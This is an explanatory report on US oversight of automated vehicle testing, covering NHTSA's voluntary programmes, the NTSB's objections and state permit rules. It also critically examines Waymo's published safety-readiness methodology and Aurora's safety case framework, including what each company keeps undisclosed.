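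The NTSB did not give NHTSA the rating it had asked for. By February 2021 it had classified both recommendations as "Open—Unacceptable Response", meaning that they still stand and that the NTSB considers the reply inadequate. In March 2023 the NTSB listed the same status and accused NHTSA of failing to provide the safeguards needed for testing on public roads (NTSB, 2023). In August 2026 the NTSB's web page on its automated vehicle cases, *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, still gave no closing date for H-19-47 or H-19-48, although it marked three other recommendations as closed. NHTSA has no legal duty to carry out either H-19-47 or H-19-48.

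### AV TEST, a second voluntary programme

In 2020, NHTSA launched the Automated Vehicle Transparency and Engagement for Safe Testing initiative (AV TEST), a public website where companies and governments could list their automated vehicle tests. For each test, a company had to enter the location, road type, vehicle type, service type, whether the operation was active and whether a safety operator was on board. It could add a link to its VSSA, but it did not have to report crashes or test results.

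The NTSB and the Center for Auto Safety both objected that this information was voluntary and too vague. The Center, a consumer group, had already petitioned NHTSA to make companies submit test data. In *NHTSA Fails the AV Test* (2020), it complained that the agency had ignored both the petition and the NTSB. NHTSA answered that the project was meant to give the public a central database of high-level information, and that mandatory reporting and safety evaluation were outside its scope. The agency added that its staff often discussed technical details with companies directly.

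This was a reasonable description of AV TEST, but it did not answer the objection. A directory of test sites can tell people whether driverless cars are coming to their town, and NHTSA never claimed that it was a safety review. The critics wanted to know why the agency had built a directory when its sister agency had asked for a review. Center for Auto Safety (2020) raised the point again in October. It said automated driving could play a significant role in a safer future, but called the refusal to require test data "an implicit encouragement of the deployment of unproven technology".

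Participation was also lower than NHTSA had forecast. Commenters doubted the program would attract 40 private participants, but the agency replied that 40 was realistic and more might follow. In June 2023 the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, counted 38 participants in total, including state governments and universities. OOIDA (2023) found that only 19 had submitted any information, and some of it was self-assessments or public relations material instead of data on safety performance. By comparison, NHTSA's crash-reporting order covered 108 manufacturers and operators.

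OOIDA supported the initiative but asked NHTSA to make reporting mandatory. FreightWaves' *NHTSA rejects call to make AV test reporting mandatory* reported that the agency again declined, saying this would go beyond the programme's scope. NHTSA had recognised early on that a company could list a test, finish it and never update the entry, and it said it would consider contacting participants whose entries were out of date. The NTSB saw a deeper problem and told NHTSA in 2021 that developers largely ignored the response guidelines because nobody evaluated their submissions.

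### Bills and proposed federal rules

Congress considered a filing requirement before the NTSB asked for one, but neither the House nor the Senate bill became law. The House bill, passed by that chamber in 2017, would have given the Department of Transportation two years to write a rule requiring safety assessments from carmakers. Until then, NHTSA's voluntary version would have been enough. The Senate bill would have required a safety evaluation within 90 days of becoming law. In return, both bills would have let each carmaker sell far more self-driving cars every year, up to 100,000 under the House bill and more than 80,000 under the Senate's.

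In August 2019, Transportation for America and 46 other national organisations wrote to Congress asking for enforceable performance standards in any future bill, such as a "vision test" to establish that a vehicle can identify the people and objects around it. This would have gone well beyond H-19-47, because a company can describe its pedestrian detection in a self-assessment without showing that it works, but would have to show this to pass a vision test. NHTSA kept raising the difficulty that someone has to decide what the test should contain and what score is good enough.

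In December 2020 NHTSA requested comments on a possible framework for ADS safety, in a notice that also discussed safety cases and UL 4600. It asked 25 questions and left open whether it would rely on guidance, regulation or both. The NTSB replied that NHTSA had its priorities in the wrong order and should first set minimum standards and collect basic information from companies. It also said NHTSA was "probably unrealistic" to believe that companies rigorously analysed the risks before testing on public roads, citing the crashes in Tempe and Las Vegas as evidence.

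Carmakers saw the notice differently. Auto Innovators, their main US trade association, listed the safety self-assessment among near-term actions. It wanted any later framework to stay within the American system of self-certification and to match rules abroad as far as possible, because many of its members sell in several countries. Matching rules abroad makes sense, because engineers would spend a great deal of time rewriting documents if every country required a different kind of evidence about the same vehicle. That benefit would come from any common requirement, including a mandatory one.

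The next federal proposal, in January 2025, was NHTSA's ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP). Companies applying to join would have to provide an independent assessment of their safety processes and report to the agency while taking part. This comes closer to H-19-48 than anything else NHTSA has proposed, because people outside the company would examine its claims. It would do nothing to meet H-19-47, since joining would be voluntary.

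NHTSA hoped to attract companies to the programme partly by offering exemptions from equipment standards. Representative Kevin Mullin, a Democrat from California, pointed out before the proposal was published that companies had recently announced expansions into other states without needing an exemption. His *Letter to NHTSA re improving AV safety data collection* (2024) made this point about a planned voluntary programme, apparently the one that became AV STEP. An exemption matters a lot to Zoox, but much less to a company that installs its system in an ordinary car. On that reasoning, AV STEP would miss many of the vehicles already on the road.

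The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 (H.R. 7390) moves the debate from self-assessments to safety cases. Safety cases are much more demanding than the assessments in the 2017 House bill, but the two questions from the Tempe crash still apply. If companies only have to write a safety case and keep it, regulators may not see its weak points until after a crash. A company has a reason to fix those weak points earlier if an official reads the safety case and can ask for the underlying records.

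A single federal requirement could spare companies from preparing different documents for different states, which would help those whose trucks cross several states in a day. If Congress also stopped states from asking for their own evidence, Pennsylvania could no longer send an application back with questions. That would be a reasonable trade as long as NHTSA asked the questions instead.

In the meantime, federal practice has changed little. In September 2026, NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still described the self-assessments as voluntary documents of "very limited benefit" that NHTSA does not evaluate. It also said there were no federal safety risk management requirements for testing these vehicles on public roads.

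### The guidance of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 NHTSA began the first revision of its 2017 guidance. It could use the revision to ask for more specific answers in the VSSA, though guidance alone would not require companies to respond. For example, it could ask how often a company checks its safety drivers, whereas the current template would accept a summary of the policy.

In his letter, Owens had promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more agreement on how to evaluate an ADS. Six years later, NHTSA was still paying for research that might produce that agreement, through its new consortium on performance standards. This supports his view that the problem was hard. It also suggests that the voluntary approach had not produced the common methods it was supposed to give the industry room to develop.

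### What states require

States regulate how vehicles operate on their roads, and some had set rules for ADS testing well before 2026. In June 2019, 21 states still had none. Arizona had rules, but they would not have stopped Uber. A company testing there without anyone on board had to state in writing that its vehicles met a few basic conditions, and the state had no process for checking the statement's accuracy. A company with an operator on board, as Uber had, did not need to file anything.

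Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash but left the rules unchanged for everyone else. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit. The NTSB's 2026 list gives no closing date for either recommendation.

California requires much more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with an operator on board, testing without one, and deployment for public use. As the NTSB described the rules in 2019, a company that wanted to test with an operator had to train its operators, test the vehicle under controlled conditions beforehand, and agree to report crashes and disengagements. Testing without an operator also required continuous remote monitoring and extensive earlier tests in conditions similar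 to those on the intended roads. Officials could ask for more documents before deciding on an application. By late January 2019, they had granted 62 permits for testing with an operator, one for testing without an operator (to Waymo), and none for deployment.

The reports that California required also gave the public information that companies had left out of their self-assessments, such as Apple's disengagement rate. In its first press release about the self-assessments, Consumer Watchdog observed that much of what people knew about the state of the technology came from these compulsory reports.

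## Waymo's published method for deciding that a release is safe

No federal rule requires Waymo to explain how it decides that a car can drive without a human, but the company has published three papers on the subject that explain much more than its VSSA does. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the company's tests and the board that reviews the results. It was published in October 2020, when Waymo's cars had covered 74,000 miles with no human driver. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo builds a safety case from those tests. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that the company checks before it approves a release.

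Waymo employees wrote all three. The 2023 paper calls itself "a methods paper, not a results paper", a description that also fits the 2025 paper.

### From one goal to three kinds of hazard

Waymo's top-level claim is that its driverless ride-hailing service achieves "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition of safety in automotive standards. Risk here combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Under ISO 26262, a risk is unreasonable when it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Some risk always remains under this definition, so someone has to decide how much society would accept.

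Engineers need acceptance criteria and validation targets to test the claim. An acceptance criterion is the condition a result must meet, and a validation target is the value that shows the result has met it. A company might require fewer injury crashes than human drivers have on the same streets, and set a target of at most one per million miles. Waymo publishes its criteria in general terms but does not publish most of its targets.

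The claim covers the whole service, including dispatch, rider support, roadside help and the remote staff who advise cars in unclear situations. It excludes test drives with a human behind the wheel, so it would not cover the arrangement that failed in Tempe. Waymo discusses test-driver fatigue in a separate paper.

Favarò and colleagues divide the hazards into three categories. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot caused by where the sensors are placed. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a fleet, such as a stranger getting into a car. The categories overlap, since a blind spot can cause a close pass. Waymo uses them largely to divide the work among its teams.

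For each known hazard, engineers trace a chain of causes. For example, low sun might keep a camera from detecting cyclists, and the car might drift towards the edge of its lane. This causes harm only if a cyclist is there and nobody avoids the collision. Waymo can measure its performance anywhere along this chain. It can count collisions, a lagging indicator that records harm after it happens, or close passes, a leading indicator that gives earlier warning. Engineers can trace these chains only for hazards they have thought of, so Waymo also searches simulations and road data for new ones.

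### Five dimensions for judging behaviour

In the 2023 paper the authors work through behavioural hazards in the most detail. They place each acceptance criterion along five dimensions:

- **Severity potential:** how bad the harm could be. Waymo draws on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and crash researchers use to grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal).
- **Conflict role:** whether the Waymo car starts a conflict by doing something surprising, or responds to someone else who does.
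- **Behavioural capability:** whether the test concerns obeying traffic law, staying out of conflicts, or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun.
- **Functionality status:** whether the system is working normally or has partly failed.
- **Level of aggregation:** whether engineers judge single events or totals and rates across many events.

The last dimension matters because an average can hide a pattern of failures. A car might avoid 99% of simulated collisions and still hit every pedestrian in a wheelchair. But looking only at single events wouldn't show whether a bad one was a fluke or happened every week. Waymo therefore uses criteria for both averages and single events.

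The dimensions work as a map of what Waymo has tested. Each testing method covers part of the map, and Waymo looks for areas that no method covers. Some areas are harder to cover because Waymo often compares its cars with human drivers, and that comparison is of little use for faults such as a failed computer, which has no obvious human equivalent. The map shows where Waymo has set a criterion, but not how demanding the criterion is.

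### The cycle of release and monitoring

Favarò and colleagues describe three stages that repeat with every release. During development, engineers write requirements and test against them. At the readiness review, Waymo predicts how a particular combination of software, vehicle and operating area will perform without a driver, and compares the prediction with its targets. After release, staff monitor the fleet to check the prediction and use what they learn to develop the next version.

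The prediction in the second stage depends heavily on what Waymo calls simulated deployments, which Webb and colleagues explain in the 2020 paper. In one version, engineers run new software through recordings of old drives. In the other, the software drives a real car with a trained operator on board, and whenever the operator takes over, engineers simulate what would have happened if the software had kept driving. The first version costs little enough to run over enormous distances, but the second is more believable because the software was driving for most of the trip.

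Both versions require Waymo to guess what other people on the road would have done. For example, if the simulated car brakes where the real one did not, Waymo has to guess how the driver behind it would have reacted. Waymo has built models of human behaviour to do this and acknowledges that they are uncertain.

Monitoring reduces the uncertainty slowly because serious crashes are rare. According to the 2023 paper, crash statistics alone are not expected to give high confidence for years. Until then, Waymo is releasing software based on a forecast. That is probably unavoidable for any company that deploys driverless cars, but it makes the quality of the forecast very important.

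### The Case Credibility Assessment

Waymo uses a three-part set of checks, the Case Credibility Assessment, to judge whether its safety case is credible. Waymo designed the assessment before writing the formal case.

In the first part, reviewers test the argument from the top down. They ask whether each acceptance criterion, including its target, is reasonable, and whether the criteria together would justify the claim that the service is safe. They also look for logical fallacies.

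In the second part, reviewers assess the evidence from the bottom up. They ask how rigorous the engineering was, whether staff followed the process consistently, and whether the tests covered enough of the situations that matter. For example, the driverless truck's dry-day range measurements would do well on rigour but badly on coverage.

The third part concerns implementation. Waymo uses internal audits and experience from the fleet to check that staff do what the safety case describes, and updates the case when something changes.

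These checks determine how Waymo writes its arguments. Each one starts with a claim that a criterion covers certain parts of the five-dimensional map. Two subclaims support it: the criterion is reasonable, and the method provides credible evidence that the system meets it. Waymo puts the argument in a table with columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. It uses ordinary language rather than Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) or another diagram, because it found ordinary language easier for staff to use and maintain.

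The last two columns address the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's criticism that people writing a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Waymo's staff have to write down what a method does not cover, name an alternative and explain why they rejected it. This is a sensible defence, and would probably catch some weak arguments if a company took it seriously. But the published template is empty, and its evidence column would contain links to internal files, so nobody outside Waymo can see whether the counter-arguments are strong.

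The people who apply the assessment also work for Waymo. Certified safety experts who did not develop the testing methods write the case, the experts responsible for those methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separates the roles better than having engineers assess their own work, but it is not independent assessment in the usual sense, because everyone involved ultimately answers to the same management.

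### The twelve readiness criteria

In the 2025 paper, Favarò and colleagues state the criteria Waymo uses at the readiness review. They deliberately omit "targets and quantitative benchmarks", so the last column of this table lists what a reader would still need to know.

| Criterion | What Waymo checks | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System safety | Staff analyse hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and reduce any risk above a target. | The risk target |
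| 2. Cybersecurity | Staff rate each vulnerability by how feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do, then deal with the substantial ones. | The cut-off for "substantial" |
| 3. Verification and validation | Each requirement has a measurable test. Staff assess the risk from any requirement that has not passed. | How many requirements have not passed |
| 4. Collision avoidance testing | When someone else causes a conflict, the car's performance is comparable with that of a model human driver. | The minimum score for each group of scenarios |
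| 5. Predicted collision risk | Staff compare predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, with a human benchmark. | The predicted rates, and the result that would count as acceptable |
| 6. Impeded progress | Staff compare the rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving with targets. | The target rates |
| 7. Rules of the road | Staff turn traffic laws into testable requirements and measure how well the car complies. | The minimum scores and target rates |
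| 8. Vulnerable road users | Staff gather results on pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists from all the criteria and judge them together. | The targets for each context |
| 9. High-severity assessment | Staff check coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, the car's performance in them, and how often new ones turn up. | The frequency at which a group becomes a priority, printed as ">X%" |
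| 10. Conservative severity estimates | Staff assume the worst plausible outcome of each bug and settle what to do about it. | The number of bugs, and how staff settled them |
| 11. Risk management | Staff escalate any risk that stays above "very low" after mitigation, and must resolve it in time. | The meaning of "very low", and the time limits |
| 12. Field safety | Staff watch the fleet for new risks and can suspend some or all of the service. | What would trigger a suspension |

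About half of the criteria deal mainly with how the car drives, and several others with whether staff have finished a process properly. A process criterion can be useful, since engineers who have to investigate every bug are less likely to ignore one that later hurts somebody. But a team can complete the paperwork and still make poor decisions, and the published text contains little about how Waymo guards against that.

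The wording of criteria 3 and 11 also seems to allow a release while some requirements have not passed their tests and some escalated risks remain open, provided that staff have assessed them and the right people have approved them. This may be reasonable, since a requirement about the cabin lights should not delay a fix for the brakes. But it would mean that Waymo could meet all twelve criteria without the car having passed every test.

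Senior staff at Waymo weigh the twelve results together and reach a partly qualitative judgement. Waymo does not add the results into a single score, and the 2025 paper states that nobody can yet calculate the total risk of an automated driving system from so many different sources.

### Who recommends and who approves

Each testing method has an owner, a technical expert who proposes its targets and writes a report on the release. The Safety Framework Steering Committee, made up of senior technical and management staff, reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release. In 2020 the board consisted of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

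The Safety Board also approves the targets. Waymo sets or reconfirms them before each evaluation, which should stop anyone from lowering them after a disappointing result. Fixing the targets in advance is one of the better features of the process, although an outsider cannot confirm that Waymo did so for a given release.

Waymo is less clear about what happens when a release misses a target. In 2023 it wrote that a miss would delay approval. In 2025 it wrote that no criterion takes formal priority over the others and that one failing indicator seldom decides whether a release is approved, although a single event has blocked a deployment in the past. These statements are probably consistent, because a delay might end with a fix or with a decision that the miss was tolerable. Waymo does not say how often it decides that a miss is tolerable.

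The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. It can remove difficult conditions such as dense fog from the operational design domain (ODD), introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage, or shift miles from one city to another. As a hypothetical example, if Waymo expected one serious crash every 5 million miles and allowed 1 million, it would expect 0.2 serious crashes. The cap reduces the total harm that a mistake can do before someone notices it, but it does not change the risk per mile for an individual passenger or pedestrian.

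### A pedestrian behind a delivery truck

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the tests that provide the evidence for criterion 4. In one test scenario, someone jumps from the back of a delivery truck double-parked on a city street into the path of a Waymo car. Waymo included this scenario when it prepared for driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix.

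This is a behavioural hazard in which the car is the responder, its systems are working normally, and the relevant capability is collision avoidance. The harm could range from a bruise to death. Waymo had good reason to examine this hazard closely because its cars had met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in the Phoenix suburbs where the service began. The new areas also had 34% more street parking and more double-parked trucks.

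Waymo compares the car with a computer model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". The model driver is idealized. It is sober, never looks away from the road, and gets three attempts at each scenario (brake, brake and swerve left, or brake and swerve right), of which Waymo keeps the best. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, the model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who was responding to a conflict someone else had started.

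In 2022 the car had to do at least as well as the model driver in each group of similar scenarios, on both the number of collisions and the number of serious injury events. Waymo defines a serious injury event by the probability that the person suffers an injury of level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The published thresholds were 10% for an adult pedestrian and 1.5% for a child. Waymo set the lower threshold for children because they are more likely to be struck by the lower part of the vehicle.

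Kusano and colleagues calculate the model driver's response time as R = a + bT, where T is how long the surprising event takes to unfold, and a and b come from data on real drivers. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering a, which makes the model driver respond faster. It uses a lower value of a for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles, but publishes neither value.

That choice can decide whether the car passes. In an invented example, the car is travelling at 25 mph (11.2 metres per second) when the person lands 18 metres ahead, and a hard stop means braking at 7 metres per second squared. A model driver who responds in 0.8 seconds travels 8.9 metres before braking and another 8.9 metres while braking, stopping just short of the person. A model driver who takes 1 second hits the person at about 12 mph. If the Waymo car hits the person at 5 mph, it does as well as the slower model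 driver at avoiding collisions and worse than the faster one, although its own behaviour is the same in both comparisons.

Engineers record many of these scenarios on a closed track, with mannequins in the dangerous positions, and then run new software through the recordings in simulation. The set for San Francisco and Phoenix had over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48% of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the real car.

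Waymo also reviewed 419 simulated collisions from test drives in which someone else had caused the conflict. Its scenario set did not cover 106 of them (25%), so engineers added more scenarios. That is a fairly large gap for a set that was nearly ready for use, though Waymo deserves credit for looking for it and publishing the figure.

Waymo reports that the car met the criterion but doesn't give a score for any group. In one group of scenarios, where a pedestrian crossed in front of the car, the new software had more simulated collisions than the previous version. Engineers found that the new software braked early and hard, whereas the old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. After they accounted for how this difference in braking also changed the model driver's response, the gap was one collision. They considered the new behaviour more cautious, noted that it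 still met the criterion, and made no further changes.

Waymo's explanation is plausible, since a pedestrian would probably prefer a car that brakes to one that squeezes past. But one extra collision raises the collision rate far more in a group of 20 scenarios than in a group of 2,000, and Waymo does not give the size of the group.

By 2025 Waymo had changed how it described the scoring. Each scenario now counts as positive, neutral or negative depending on whether the car does better than the model driver, the same or worse, and the minimum net score varies by group of scenarios. In a hypothetical group of 100 scenarios, the car might do better in nine, worse in six and the same in 85, for a net score of plus three. It would pass if the minimum were zero and fail if it were plus five. The published text does not rule out a negative minimum, which would be weaker than the 2022 rule.

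The owner of collision avoidance testing would put the score in a report. Other staff would combine it with further evidence on pedestrians under criterion 8. The steering committee would then make its recommendation, and the Safety Board might approve the release with fewer miles driven in the busiest areas. Waymo does not publish the reports or the Safety Board's decisions.

Even without those documents, it is clear that this method leaves out some risks. It doesn't assess whether the car was already going too fast as it passed the truck, which Waymo treats as part of a separate category, staying out of conflicts. The collision count also excludes crashes in which a following driver hits the back of the car after it brakes. The method tests only working systems, so showing that the car can handle a failed sensor takes separate evidence. Waymo acknowledges these limits and says its other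 methods cover failures and further kinds of risk.

### What Waymo withholds, and its reasons

Waymo withholds most of its thresholds, each release's results against them, and the completed safety case. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports every collision and minor contact in the operations studied, along with every contact that would probably have occurred if the operator had not taken over. Waymo has also published studies of its crash rates. These publications show how the cars performed on the road, but not whether a particular release met its targets.

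Waymo has given several reasons for withholding the rest. In 2020 Webb and colleagues wrote that "the specific scenarios and metrics are proprietary". In 2023 the company described the method as a necessary first step and the arguments as "a separate contribution". In 2025 it wrote that industry and regulators would have to agree on minimum benchmarks, and should first discuss which metrics to use.

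The last of these is a good reason not to present Waymo's targets as a standard for everyone, but a weaker reason to keep them private, since people can hardly discuss how strict a benchmark should be if the most experienced company does not reveal its own. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo's blog post about the paper, chief safety officer Mauricio Peña said he hoped to help officials and the public understand "what ‘safe enough’ truly looks like". The paper explains what Waymo measures but does not disclose the targets a release must meet.

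Waymo has also gone to court over public access to records about its permit application. In early 2021 it applied to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its cars. That October, the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested records about the application under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied redacted copies, and the requester challenged some of the redactions. The DMV then said it would release everything unless a court stopped it, according to *Superior Court Decision Provides Roadmap for Protecting Trade Secret Information* (2022), a note by the law firm O'Hagan Meyer.

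Waymo sued on 21 January 2022. It argued that other companies would hesitate to invest in automated driving in California if the state kept releasing trade secrets, according to Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets*. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* reported that the disputed passages included how Waymo planned to handle emergencies and how it analysed collisions. Gizmodo's writer thought some of this sounded more like "dirty laundry" than a trade secret.

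The Superior Court in Sacramento ruled for Waymo on 22 February, according to Slashdot's *Waymo To Keep Robotaxi Safety Details Secret, Court Rules*. Engadget wrote that the company had "won the case", but Waymo had asked for a preliminary injunction, which blocks disclosure before a trial settles the dispute.

The suit was about public access, since the DMV already had the unredacted application. A regulator's access is a safeguard if the regulator has the time and expertise to use it, but it does not help an outside engineer who wants to check the reasoning, or a resident who wants to know what the car will do when a fire engine blocks the street.

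Waymo makes some information about its technology public. In December 2025, after robotaxis had been involved in several pet deaths, it published an account of how its AI models work together. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) described this as an attempt to build trust. A general account of the models may be of little use to a competitor, and the same could be true of a pass mark.

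### Criticism without the numbers

Defenders of this kind of publication can point out that it lets people find fault with a company's reasoning without seeing its data, which a two-page summary of the company's commitment to safety would not. Readers can ask why Waymo's reviewers are all internal, whether any missed target should stop a release, and who sets the standard. Waymo uses a definition under which society's moral concepts determine which risks are unreasonable, but it bases its targets on the expertise of its own staff, and the public cannot comment on those targets because it has never seen them.

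Publishing a method in advance can also make later results more trustworthy. Favarò and colleagues hoped it would ease concerns about confirmation bias and selective reporting. Medical researchers register their trials for a similar reason. If they announce beforehand what they will measure, they cannot quietly switch to whichever measure came out best. But this only works if they later report the measure they announced, and Waymo has not reported most of its scores on the measures it announced.

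That is why the opposing view is stronger on the most important question, whether a particular release was safe enough. If a critic says that a release was too dangerous around pedestrians, Waymo can reply that it met the targets, and the critic has no way to show otherwise. Critics can use crash statistics to check whether the cars crash less often than human drivers, but not whether Waymo's forecasts were accurate, because the forecasts are not public. Waymo says its data from the road "validate" its predictions, but only the company can make that comparison.

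Some of the secrecy is easier to defend than the rest. Waymo spent years building its library of scenarios, and a competitor could save a lot of work by copying it. Raw results could also mislead people. Engineers choose many of the scenarios because they are difficult, so even an excellent car might hit a worrying number of simulated pedestrians. Despite these problems, Waymo could still publish the minimum score for each group and how far above or below it the release scored. Readers would still have to trust the scenarios and the simulator, but they could see where the car was weakest and whether Waymo had approved it anyway.

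A regulator could ask for the same figures in confidence. In its April 2021 comments on NHTSA's proposed framework, Waymo suggested that regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own detailed safety cases. Self-certification alone would not give officials those figures.

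## Aurora's Safety Case Framework

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published a framework of claims that it must support before it decides on a release. Waymo, by contrast, has published the method it uses to make that decision. Aurora first published its framework in August 2021, nearly four years before its trucks carried freight without a driver. The framework does not include the evidence for the claims.

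### One top claim and five subclaims

The top claim is that "Aurora's self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Aurora divides this claim into five subclaims on the framework's web page. Nat Beuse, the company's chief safety officer, counted 460 claims under them in a slide presentation, *Autonomous Vehicles* (Beuse, 2024).

| Subclaim | In plain words | Claims in 2024 |
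|---|---|---|
| G1. Proficient | The vehicle drives acceptably safely when everything works as intended. | 239 |
| G2. Fail-safe | The vehicle stays acceptably safe when something breaks, such as a sensor or a tyre. | 45 |
| G3. Continuously improving | Aurora evaluates and fixes every problem it identifies that poses an unreasonable risk. | 57 |
| G4. Resilient | The vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events. Most cybersecurity claims belong here. | 79 |
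| G5. Trustworthy | The company itself deserves trust, because of its safety culture and its openness with regulators and the public. | 40 |

Just over half of the claims concern normal driving. The counts show where Aurora has split its argument into the most pieces, which may not be where the risk is greatest. One claim about brakes could matter more than fifty others, and Aurora could raise the total by splitting its claims into smaller ones.

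Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* (2022) explains "acceptably safe" by comparing it to non-slip showers and seat belts, which reduce a risk without removing it. Aurora doesn't quantify the residual risk it accepts.

As worded, G3 covers only the problems that Aurora identifies. If engineers overlooked a hazard, G3 could still be true while the truck was dangerous, and Aurora would have to catch the hazard through its work on the other subclaims.

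### The claim about safety performance indicators

Aurora numbers its claims so that each extra digit marks one level down. G3.1, directly under "continuously improving", is the claim that "safety performance indicators are measured, analyzed, and used to monitor safety". A safety performance indicator is a measurement that can warn of rising risk. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives hard braking as an example. A single hard stop may be the right response to a surprise, but a rising rate may mean something has changed, and staff would investigate.

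To support G3.1, Aurora would need a list of its indicators, the level at which each one triggers an investigation, the readings, and records of what staff did about them. When Aurora (2021) announced the framework, it said the evidence for a claim might consist of test results, peer reviews, audits or assessments. In the 2025 report, it names kinds of data it may use, including reaction times, system faults and the distance to other road users. The report's section on indicators contains no readings, trigger levels or account of an actual investigation.

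The choice of trigger level matters, and the wording of G3.1 would permit either of the two levels in this invented example. Trucks brake hard twice per 1,000 miles on average, so staff expect 12 hard stops in 6,000 miles. If the stops are independent of one another, chance alone would produce 18 or more, an apparent increase of at least half, in about 6% of such stretches. With a trigger level of 18, engineers would investigate each of these false alarms. A level of 25 would produce few false alarms but might let a real fault continue for thousands of miles.

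A company can also measure the wrong things. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) examines how a developer can know that its chosen indicators are enough to keep a safety case valid. The paper treats this as a further argument that needs scrutiny, and proposes "meta-SPIs", indicators for checking the existing ones. A meta-SPI might count the near misses that no existing indicator had warned about.

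G3.1 could be true of an unsafe truck, even with well-chosen indicators, because it requires only that staff take readings and use them, not that the readings be good. Evidence that the truck drives well has to come from other parts of the safety case, mostly under G1.

### A claim five steps down

Aurora published the top four levels of its framework in 2021 and has quoted a few of the more detailed claims elsewhere. In *Assurance Through Safety Cases*, Beuse and Lieu (2023) discuss claim G5.1.1.1.3, that Aurora keeps reviewing the industry's current standards and best practices and records how it follows them. This claim is five steps below the top claim on the "trustworthy" branch.

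They also list the evidence they would expect for it: a procedure for finding new standards, a library of the standards Aurora has found, and documents showing how Aurora conforms to them. They would also expect evidence under G1 that engineers turned those standards into vehicle requirements.

Very little of this is public. In the Driverless Safety Report, Aurora names several standards, including ISO 26262 and UL 4600, and says it has "internally assessed" its conformance to a number of voluntary standards. The report doesn't include the assessments.

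Beuse and Lieu left the names of the standards out of the claim so that Aurora could drop an outdated standard without rewriting its argument. This is sensible for the engineers who maintain the framework, but it makes the claim harder for an outsider to challenge, because the claim would not clearly be false if Aurora failed to meet a particular standard.

### Tailoring the framework to a truck and a route

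Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) calls the framework "a generic blueprint". Aurora selects claims from the blueprint to make a separate safety case for each combination of vehicle, operational design domain (ODD) and stage of development, a step it calls tailoring. A case for the Dallas to Houston freight route would therefore differ from one for passenger cars in a city.

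Aurora's safety case changes most when the human operator is removed. While an operator supervises the truck, Aurora has to show that it hires and trains operators properly and that only qualified ones can get the keys. For a driverless truck, Aurora "tailors out" most of these claims because they no longer apply, and "tailors in" others, such as the claim that the truck can bring itself to a safe state after a fault.

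In December 2022, Aurora (2022) reported about 200 claims for a vehicle with an operator, almost 500 for one without an operator, and about 550 for a driverless vehicle that a customer owns and runs. The last two figures are higher than the 460 Beuse gave in 2024. Aurora may have merged or cut some claims by then, or Beuse may have counted only one tailored case. His slides give 460 as the total under the top claim without explanation.

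### From framework to closed safety case

Beuse and Lieu call the framework the "superset" because it includes claims for every kind of operation. It lets engineers decide how to support each claim. A safety case collects the evidence for the claims that apply.

Aurora has not always kept to this distinction. *Welcome to Safety Case 101* introduces the framework as an "evidence-supported argument", and the December 2022 post describes it as containing thousands of pieces of evidence. Someone who read only those descriptions might expect the published version to include the evidence.

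After tailoring, Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which gathers two kinds of evidence. Product evidence includes specifications, test plans and test results. Process evidence, which can include internal audits, shows that staff produced those documents rigorously, with review and some independence. For a claim about maintenance, Aurora suggests its maintenance requirements and procedures as evidence. These documents would show what mechanics are supposed to do, but Aurora would also need service records to show that they did it.

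Staff then assess whether the evidence satisfies the claim. They report each quarter to the Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders and executives. Once a case is complete, the board can approve the planned operation, restrict it or postpone it.

Aurora calls a claim or case "closed" when it is complete, which does not mean that every test succeeded. According to the Driverless Safety Report, a claim closes when the requirement behind it passes. If the requirement fails, staff identify the resulting risk and resolve it, reduce it or ask the board to accept it. Waymo's criteria leave similar room for judgement. Accepting a minor risk can be reasonable, but Aurora does not disclose in the report how many failed requirements its executives have accepted, or which ones.

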